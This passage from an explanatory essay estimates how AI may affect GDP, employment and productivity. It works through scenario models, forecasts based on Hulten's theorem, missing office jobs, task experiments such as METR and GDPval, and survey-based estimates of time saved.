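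GDP could also rise for a time while consumers struggle. CitriniResearch puts consumer spending at 70% of GDP. If consumer spending fell by 5%, GDP would lose 3.5%, and all other spending would have to rise by about 12% to offset that. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2% of GDP in early 2026. If AI investment alone had to fill the gap, it would have to almost triple, and domestic firms would have to make all the extra equipment, because imports don't count toward GDP. This could happen for a year or two, but it would be hard to sustain.

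Citadel Securities argued that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all labour, hardly any new investment, no government response and unlimited computing power. It expected computing power to become more expensive as firms automated more, until people were cheaper for some tasks. These are reasonable grounds for doubting an endless downward spiral, but an ordinary recession requires much less. In the example above, replacing a tenth of the workers was enough to cut household spending.

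Citadel Securities also cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers from a year earlier and survey data showing stable daily use of AI at work. These figures suggested that mass displacement wasn't imminent in early 2026, but they aren't evidence of what would happen if it occurred.

A milder version of CitriniResearch's story, in which output per person grows while wages stagnate, is consistent with the accounts, because the identity limits only total income, not how workers and owners divide it. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the story to the "Engels' pause", when this happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Robert Allen, the economist who named the pause, thinks a similar one began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s, long before generative AI.

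### Can automation lower GDP even if everything sells?

Automation can also reduce GDP even when businesses have enough customers. This argument comes from research on so-so automation, an idea Acemoğlu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. As the previous section explained, so-so automation replaces workers without saving much money.

In their framework, automating a task takes work away from the people who did it, but it also lowers costs and prices, and the extra sales create work in the tasks that machines still can't do. Wages can rise overall if the cost saving is large, but they fall if it is small, because workers lose the task and get little in return.

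New tasks for people can offset job losses. Korinek and colleagues note that in Acemoğlu and Restrepo's estimates, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but amounted to only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

GDP can fall if people respond to lower wages by working less. With the amount of capital held constant, we can rearrange the formula for TFP to get:

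change in output = cost saving + (labour's share × change in hours)

The cost saving, as a percentage of GDP, equals TFP growth. Suppose automation saves 0.2% of GDP and lowers wages by 2%, and people work 0.5% fewer hours for every 1% that wages fall, so hours fall by 1%. If labour's share of income is 60%, output changes by 0.2 − (0.6 × 1), or −0.4%, while output per hour rises by 0.6%. GDP therefore falls even though productivity rises and firms save money on every task they automate.

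If the cost saving were 1% instead of 0.2%, and hours fell by the same amount, GDP would rise by 0.4%. The danger to GDP therefore comes from automation that saves little, not from automation that works very well.

A fall in GDP of this kind isn't always an equal loss to the people involved. Someone who chooses not to work at the lower wage gains free time, but someone who wants to work at the going wage and can't find a job gets no such benefit.

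### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The examples so far have treated output and unemployment separately or assumed one of them. Korinek and colleagues built a model that calculates both together. It was published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI and can benefit if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues present the conclusions as their own views and disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude as a research and writing assistant.

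In the model, firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). When AI takes over tasks, firms need fewer people in these occupations. Their wages fall only gradually, so firms also cut jobs. Workers who lose their jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and unemployment rises if other employers can't hire them fast enough.

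Korinek and colleagues then made three sets of assumptions about 2030. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of all tasks in the economy and raises productivity on them by about 35%. In the substantial scenario, it affects 12% of tasks and raises productivity on them by 57%. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30% of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them. AI also does 90% of the work on those tasks without a person, and it creates no new tasks for people.

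| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

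Unemployment and output rise together in these scenarios because machines produce far more than the unemployed would have. In a normal recession, by contrast, unemployment rises because output falls. In the extreme scenario, about 8% fewer people have jobs than without AI, but GDP is 32% higher. The hours identity means output per worker must be about 45% higher.

Much of this comes from investment. The capital stock is 56% larger than without AI, while TFP is only 13% higher. Unemployment still lowers GDP, though. By a rough calculation, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about another 4% higher if the extra unemployed people had jobs.

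Nearly all of the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital. GDP is about a third larger than it would be without AI and labour's share is about a quarter smaller, so workers as a group earn almost exactly the same. Workers in cognitive occupations together earn 31% less, and workers in other occupations together gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' incomes at their no-AI level would require transfers of about 9% of GDP.

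These results depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, a displaced lawyer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, despite evidence that people who change occupation lose pay. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that AI job losses weaken spending and cause layoffs elsewhere. Because the model assumes that everything the economy produces is sold, it can't settle the argument between CitriniResearch and Citadel Securities.

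Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it, and how much time it would save. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 and unemployment at 4.6%. This result reflects the public's expectations, which varied widely. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it.

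The paper describes AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. That fits both the modest scenario and the start of a more extreme one, because the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

### How many office jobs are missing?

AI may already be reducing employment without many layoffs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main estimate, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), was that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would have led us to expect.

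The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there were about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

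The estimate of missing jobs depends on the assumed employment trend. A trend steeper by 100,000 jobs a year would add about 700,000 to the gap over the seven years since 2019. The estimate also depends on which industries are included. Earlier in 2026, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimated a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He put about 2 million of the missing jobs in professional and business services, 735,000 in finance and 246,000 in information.

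The researchers also cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then had to shrink. Levanon had argued that overhiring was not enough to explain the larger gap he found, because employment in these industries had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022 before it began to fall behind. But his argument doesn't rule out the effect of higher interest rates, which rose at about the same time.

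RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, because its work matters more if AI is displacing many people, though this isn't a reason to reject the estimate. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Failing to hire a person affects GDP in the same way as cutting a job. If all 1.5 million were unemployed and could each have added $100,000 of value a year, GDP would be $150 billion a year lower than it could have been, a loss of about 0.5%. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of them are likely among the 4.4 million people who filled jobs elsewhere. For each person whose job elsewhere adds half as much value, the loss is half as large.

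Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that employment in the main white-collar industries had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while their contribution to GDP had continued to grow, so output per worker must have risen. AI could be the cause, but firms that had overhired could also have cut staff without losing output, and a smaller share of junior workers would also raise average output per worker.

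### Are young office workers losing out to AI?

The most detailed evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

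The researchers compared people within the same firms, so a firm that was doing badly wouldn't produce this result. But something other than AI could have hit exposed occupations especially hard. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a study by Iscenko and Millet that also found that job postings fell more for exposed occupations. The fall began in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its timing fitted the rise in interest rates better than ChatGPT's release. AI therefore can't have caused the start of the decline, though it could have made the decline deeper or longer.

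The Burning Glass and RAISE US study has more recent data from job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. That share hardly changed in the broader economy. The comparison period includes the hiring boom after the pandemic, which may have been stronger in the industries that now use AI. Irwin and Brown also report a warning that young people could lose the chance to gain experience. This would hurt GDP later, because fewer of them would become senior staff.

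Carollo and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI was having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and that most of the transition was probably still to come. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, likewise concluded that the effect on total employment was probably small, but that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties.

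An analysis from the Budget Lab at Yale, published by Brookings, found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against rapid automation of whole occupations up to mid-2025. But the mix would also stay the same if law firms, banks and software companies all cut their hiring of beginners at a similar rate.

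## How large an effect on GDP should we expect?

Many forecasts of AI's effect on national output start from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the very small economy described earlier, a law firm sold $20,000 of advice to a furniture manufacturer and GDP was $100,000. Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing the advice by 10%. The firm then needs $2,000 less of labour and other resources, and if those resources produce something else worth $2,000, GDP rises by 2%. This is the advice's share of GDP, 20%, times the cost saving, 10%. In general:

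TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

The saving from AI is what remains after paying for it, so automation that is only slightly cheaper than the labor it replaces ("so-so automation") adds little to GDP. As Korinek and colleagues point out, the effect on total factor productivity (TFP) depends on how much the cost of a task falls, not on whether a person does it faster with AI or the AI does it alone.

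The theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes, and the original share becomes a poor measure of the value of further savings. For moderate changes the error is minor. In one example from Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution is 2.9%.

Hulten also assumed efficient markets, in which an hour of work adds as much to output as it costs, whichever firm pays for it. Suppose AI frees an hour of work that costs $50. Under Hulten's formula, the gain is $50. But if a firm with market power hires the worker for that hour and sells what she produces for $60, the gain is $60. If she spends the hour winning a customer from a rival firm, GDP may not rise at all.

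The formula predicts the effect on GDP only if somebody uses the freed resources. If the people AI replaces stay unemployed, as in Case B, TFP still rises by about the predicted amount but GDP doesn't. If they keep their jobs but sit idle, as in Case D, neither rises.

### An illustration with office pay

Suppose office workers' pay is 30% of GDP, AI saves 5% of their hours at no cost, and they spend all the saved time on work of equal value. GDP then rises by 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%.

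These figures are only an illustration, but 30% is a plausible share of GDP for office work. Korinek and colleagues report that management, professional, sales and office jobs make up 62% of American employment, and they put labour's share of income at 60%. If people in these jobs earned only average pay, they would receive about 37% of GDP. But the group includes nurses and schoolteachers, who mostly don't do office work.

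The 1.5% is a one-time rise in the level of GDP. If AI spreads over three years, growth is about 0.5 percentage points a year higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. For growth to stay higher for another three years, AI would have to save roughly another 5% of hours.

If half the saved time became slack, the gain would be only 0.75%. On the other hand, businesses may respond to higher productivity by investing more. Suppose capital eventually grows by the same percentage as output, and hours don't change. Capital's share of income is 40%, so the TFP formula becomes:

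output growth = TFP growth + (0.4 × output growth)

Output growth is then TFP growth divided by 0.6, so the 1.5% TFP gain raises output by 2.5%. This could take many years, because firms need time to build and install the extra capital.

### Could we see a gain of this size?

An extra 0.5 points a year would be hard to see in GDP. *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (Fixler and Grimm, 2005) reports that real GDP growth averaged 3.4% between 1983 and 2002, but the annualised rate for a single quarter ranged from −3.0% to 9.3%. The standard deviation of these quarterly rates, a measure of how far they typically are from their average, was 2.4 points.

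Averaging over several years removes some of this variation, but not enough to make an AI effect of 0.5 points stand out. If each quarter were independent of the others, the average over three years would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points (2.4 ÷ √12), so the effect would be smaller than the ordinary variation between three-year periods. It would have to last about 23 years to be twice the standard deviation of the average. In reality, good quarters tend to follow good quarters, so averaging removes less of the variation than this calculation assumes.

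Revisions add more uncertainty. From 2000 to 2024, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) revised its estimate of a quarter's annualised growth by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first release and the third, two months later. These revisions have become much smaller since the early 2010s, but the estimates keep changing for years. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones and found an average difference of about 1.2 percentage points.

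Annual growth figures are more reliable than quarterly ones because some of the quarterly errors cancel out. In an older BEA presentation, the average revision to annual nominal GDP growth for 1983 to 2009 was 0.28 to 0.39 percentage points, depending on how early the estimate was. An effect of 0.5 points is a little larger than that, so revisions alone probably wouldn't hide it for long. The harder problem is that nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without AI, and even a perfect measurement of GDP wouldn't show that.

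### One formula, two forecasts

Two papers first released in 2024 used Hulten's theorem to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years, and their results differed by a factor of about ten. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) predicted a gain of no more than 0.66%, while *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) predicted 6.8%.

Both split the formula into four parts. They multiply the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with by the proportion of those tasks on which using AI would be profitable, which gives the affected tasks' share of GDP. They then multiply the average saving in labour costs by labour's share of value added, because they assume AI saves labour but not buildings or machines.

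In November 2026, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* set out the inputs side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks on which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
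| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

Multiplying them out gives:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but Aghion and Bunel's is higher every time, and the differences multiply.

The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time that each job's tasks take. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities each job requires, which put American exposure at about 60%. That study didn't estimate a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP was similar.

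Both took the 23% for profitability from research on computer vision, software that interprets images. That research estimated that American firms would find AI worth paying for in 23% of the vision tasks it could do, at the prices of the time. Acemoglu used this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

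To estimate labour savings, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment with programmers, which found a larger effect but which Acemoglu had left out because the task was very narrow. They also used a later, higher figure for customer service.

Using the lowest and highest inputs they considered reasonable, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They also estimated the effect if AI matched earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by about 1.3 points when European industry adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. This second method avoids guessing four inputs, but it assumes that AI will be as important as electricity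 or computers, which is a large part of what we want to know.

Other forecasts mostly lie between these results. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives a range of 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios imply TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030, according to the MIT Stone Center.

### Which inputs are out of date?

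The 23% is now the hardest input to defend. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for, had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. At Aghion and Bunel's rate of 22% a year, it would have fallen by only about half in three years. Cheaper tokens don't make every task equally cheaper, because a system may use many more tokens on each task, and companies' total spending on language models doubled in the months before Fortune's report. Even so, it is no longer reasonable to assume that AI will be profitable on the same share of tasks for ten years.

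Correcting this input alone doesn't bring Acemoglu's forecast up to Aghion and Bunel's. If we raise the 23% to 50% and leave his other figures as they are, his forecast rises to 1.4% over ten years. At 80%, it rises to 2.3%, about a third of theirs.

Acemoglu's 20% figure for exposure also looks low. Korinek and colleagues use data on how people work with Anthropic's Claude to estimate that, by mid-2026, AI was already affecting tasks that made up 14% of the economy's work. It would be surprising if that share rose by only six more points by 2034. Acemoglu's 27% labour saving looks more plausible. It is just above the bottom of the range that Korinek and colleagues assume for cost reductions in mid-2026, about 26 to 36%.

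The same paper's estimates for mid-2026 allow a rough calculation of how large the effect should be already. The 14% only counts tasks on which people use AI at all, and they don't use it every time. Korinek and colleagues assume that they use it 10% of the time, based on surveys of how many firms use AI. Measured in logarithms, as in their model, the cost reductions are 0.30 to 0.45. With labour's share at 60%, the low end is:

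0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025

The high end is 0.0038, so AI would have raised TFP by a total of 0.25 to 0.4% since 2024, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. The 10% is an unreliable input to this calculation, because the share of firms that use AI isn't the same as the share of work they do with it. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the effect would be well within the ordinary variation in growth. So even if AI eventually transforms the economy, we shouldn't expect to see much of its effect in GDP yet.

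### Why slow tasks limit the gain

A GDP gain of less than 1% is plausible even though AI can already do some office tasks many times faster than a person, because most work also includes tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a consultant spends four hours drafting a report and six interviewing the client's staff and getting managers to agree. If AI makes drafting 100 times faster, the report takes just over six hours instead of ten. Her output per hour rises by about 66%, and making the AI another 100 times faster would add almost nothing.

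The same applies to a whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy might only double in size. It would roughly double if each industry started with half the workers and people always wanted articles and buildings in the same proportions, because even if writers retrained as builders, the number of buildings could at most double.

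As writing gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on buildings. Writing's share in Hulten's formula therefore shrinks, and each further improvement in writing adds less to GDP. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s.

We can use this reasoning to set an upper limit for the office-pay illustration. Suppose AI did all office work for free, the former office workers moved to other jobs, and people still wanted goods and services in the same proportions. The economy would then need only 70% of its resources to produce what it does now. Using all of them would raise GDP by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Spread over 15 years, that would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to normal American growth of about 2%, for a total of between 4 and 5% a year.

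This is close to the figure that the economists Moll and Imas suggested in September 2026 in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, though they reached it differently. They were responding to predictions from people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

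One approach is to think about the level of GDP before its growth rate. To be twice as rich in 15 years, we would need growth to average 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. People who find that growth rate plausible may find a hundredfold rise in income less plausible.

Moll and Imas accept that standard economic theory allows such growth. If machines can replace people in every task, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. But the growth would also require fast automation across the whole economy, customers for the extra output, and AI that greatly speeds up research without causing cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

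People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. Moll and Imas doubt this, because many jobs are too messy to automate completely, some services depend on a relationship with another person, and some physical inputs are scarce. If these stay expensive, they will take up a larger share of spending. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year up to 2033, which is a much weaker claim than their baseline.

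How much slow tasks matter depends on how easily people can replace them with fast ones. In the opinion-article example, an article can't replace a home. But a company might replace a consultant's visit with an AI-written report, and would then benefit more from cheap writing. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but note that some published estimates support this assumption and others contradict it.

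Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the same assumption and find that it slows growth for decades. In a preliminary version of their model from January 2026, automation speeds up research as well as production, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been if growth hadn't accelerated. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's answers to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past.

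Computers are a good precedent for the general argument. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, our desktop computers give each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but our productivity hasn't risen in proportion.

### New products and faster research

Hulten's formula starts from work people already do. A medicine that nobody has invented has no share of today's GDP, so the formula gives it no value, however useful it might become. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for leaving out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of research could make progress by using computing power.

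Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their 0.68 points, and say their estimate may therefore be too low. Savings on existing tasks stop adding to growth once everyone has adopted AI, but a faster flow of new ideas could keep growth higher permanently. They give the examples of AlphaFold, an AI system used in research on proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. But research has slow tasks too. Even with a list of several million possible materials, laboratories still have to make and test them.

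In a talk at the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel presented an estimate that allows for AI's use in developing software and other lasting assets. The estimated gain in labour productivity is up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is somewhat higher than Aghion and Bunel's main estimate.

More research doesn't reliably bring faster growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. One explanation is that the easier discoveries came first, so each new one takes more work. If so, AI would have to make researchers more and more productive just to keep growth steady.

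Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect by 2030. In their model, the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so a 5% rise in GDP buys 5% more research. This raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out the possibility that AI-assisted research produces better AI, which could speed up research further.

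That feedback is central to the case for very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at Epoch AI, argue that AI that could broadly replace human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times faster. The human workforce grows slowly, but firms could add AI workers as fast as they could build computers, and use the extra output to build more computers. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled this out.

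Their argument depends on AI doing nearly everything, including the physical work of building factories and running experiments. Office AI alone leaves those slow tasks in place. Faster research is therefore a reason to expect larger gains in the 2030s and later, but little reason to expect a large rise in GDP by 2026.

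## Do the hours saved at work become extra output?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that people put the time AI saves to equally productive use. So far, researchers' estimates of the gains tend to be largest for single tasks, smaller over a working week and smallest in firms' results. Hardly anyone has measured what people produced in the time they saved.

### What does a task experiment measure?

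In a typical experiment, researchers give people a task, let half of them use AI, and compare how long the two groups take. In one of the best-known early experiments, from 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40%. A later review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by The Nightly, found average productivity gains of 15 to 30% in real-world settings.

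AI saves a smaller share of the time spent on a whole job than on one task, because it doesn't speed up everything else. Waiting for other people also limits the gain. If a consultant drafts reports faster but her manager still takes two days to approve each one, clients may get their reports hardly any sooner. An experiment that ends when she hands in a report also doesn't count the time others later spend correcting it.

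*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this last problem with two imaginary analysts. Each has to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand, and each gets the same AI draft. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and sends it off after six minutes. By the stopwatch, the second analyst saved 84 minutes and the first only 56. But somebody else has to deal with the two wrong figures the second analyst left in. If that takes more than 28 minutes, the second analyst has saved less time overall than the first.

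Lijo therefore proposes measuring two things: the time AI saves, and how many more errors get through than before. From these we can calculate how costly an error would have to be to cancel out the saving:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it is worth using when a typical error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to fix. A wrong colour on a slide takes much less time than that, but a wrong figure in a board paper could take more.

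If a consultant uses AI and someone at the client's firm has to correct the work, the consultant's firm will look more productive and the client's firm less productive. GDP might not rise at all, even though an experiment on the consultant alone would show a large gain.

### What do the newer experiments show?

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real issues, such as bugs and new features, in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each issue. The developers took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed.

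Lijo re-analysed METR's public data and found that the slowdown was either 19% or 24%, depending on how the results are averaged. The choice of average can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a ten-hour task to seven. The first task takes 100% longer and the second takes 30% less time, so the average change is a 35% increase, but the total falls from eleven hours to nine. The total matters more for GDP because it determines how many hours are left for other work.

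The developers also did each issue only once, with or without AI, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The developers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the 19% is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now.

Checking and redoing AI's work can greatly reduce the time it saves. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, in 2025, it said that its best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure excludes the time a person needs to review the output and redo the work when the AI fails. With this time included, the GDPval paper estimated that GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, saving them 11 to 28% of their time.

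Better models should save more time because they fail less often, but review limits the gain as long as an expert checks every output. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, experts could work at most 3.6 times as fast, because the review takes about 28% as long as the original task. To go faster, they would have to review outputs more quickly or stop reviewing some of them.

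A firm could also hand the checking to another AI. Lijo tested an AI reviewer that checked draft briefs for wrong figures. When Lijo told it the true error rate of the AI that wrote the drafts, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. No people took part, so this is evidence only about AI reviewers.

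### How much time do workers say they save?

Experiments cover a few chosen tasks, so economists use surveys to estimate the time saved across all work. Since August 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have included questions about AI in a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used AI at work in the past week how many more hours the same amount of work would have taken without it.

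The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) explains how Bick, Blandin and Deming used answers from November 2024 to estimate the time saved across the economy. AI users saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average fell to 1.4% of all working hours when they included people who hadn't used AI, whose saving was zero.

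Finally, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the savings into a standard model of production, which treats saved hours as extra labour. Output rises by a smaller percentage than labour does, because the amount of capital doesn't change. If labour's share of income is 60%, for example, 1.4% more labour raises output by 0.84%. Their model also uses data on hourly pay, and they estimated a 1.1% gain in productivity.

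The savings have grown since then. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate them at 1.8% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If each saved hour still adds as much to productivity as in their first estimate, AI had raised productivity by about 1.7% in total by mid-2026. Only the increase over the previous year, about 0.3 percentage points, adds to that year's growth. A similar calculation by *The Economist* in February 2026, reported by The Nightly, gave 0.25 to 0.5 points for the previous year.

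A total of 1.7% is several times the 0.25 to 0.4% we calculated in the previous section from the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from how much people use AI. Their assumptions imply that people use it for about 1.4% of the economy's work. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, people in the survey used it for 6.3% of their working hours.

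Both results depend on how much people produce in the hours they save. Bick, Blandin and Deming get 1.1% by assuming that a saved hour is as productive as any other hour. If half the saved time produced nothing of value, the gain by mid-2026 would be about 0.85% instead of 1.7%. The St. Louis Fed acknowledges that workers who finish sooner without telling their employers may take the time as leisure on the job, which makes them better off but doesn't raise productivity.

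The saved time is also divided among many workers. The FRED Blog reports that 39.2% of workers used AI for work each week in the second quarter of 2026, so the average user saved a little over two hours a week. In a firm of 100 people that matched these averages, AI would save about 87 hours a week, as much as two full-time employees work. But those hours would be split among 39 people and come at different times, so a manager couldn't easily use them to take on another client or do without two employees.

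Even people who do the same work differ in how much they use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation, including which ones they did with AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But for every task, at most 70% of the people doing it used AI, and for most tasks fewer than half did.

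This leaves a lot of room for growth. Bick and colleagues write the total gain as a sum over all tasks:

productivity gain = sum of (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they use it)

If a task makes up 2% of all work, 30% of the people doing it use AI, and AI makes them 25% more productive, using AI for that task raises overall productivity by 0.15%. The gain would be 0.3% if 60% used AI, even if AI didn't improve. Bick and colleagues found that people who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, compared with an average of 4.7 tasks. This suggests that people find more uses for AI as they gain experience, although early users may have been keener from the start.

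### Why can self-reported savings mislead?

People in these surveys had to guess how long their week's work would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. The developers in METR's experiment believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Survey answers can also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Bick, Blandin and Deming revised their 2024 results after they changed the order of their questions.

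People also know more about their own time than about other people's. The analyst who sent off her brief after six minutes would truthfully report saving 84 minutes. The colleague who spent an hour finding the wrong figures might not know that AI was involved.

Lijo's model of checking shows how large this error could be. In one example, finding an error in an AI draft takes five minutes on average, and a missed error takes up ten hours of other people's time. Suppose a worker believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If the true error rate is high enough that she still checks a little, she spends about 12 minutes less on each task than a worker who knows the true rate, so she would report a larger saving. But the total time is 33.5 minutes higher once we include the time other people spend on the errors she missed.

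The survey question also assumes that people would have done the same work without AI. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a 20-page appendix that would have taken her six hours. She could honestly say that AI saved her six hours. But if she wouldn't have written the appendix without AI, she hasn't gained six hours for other work, and the appendix may be worth very little.

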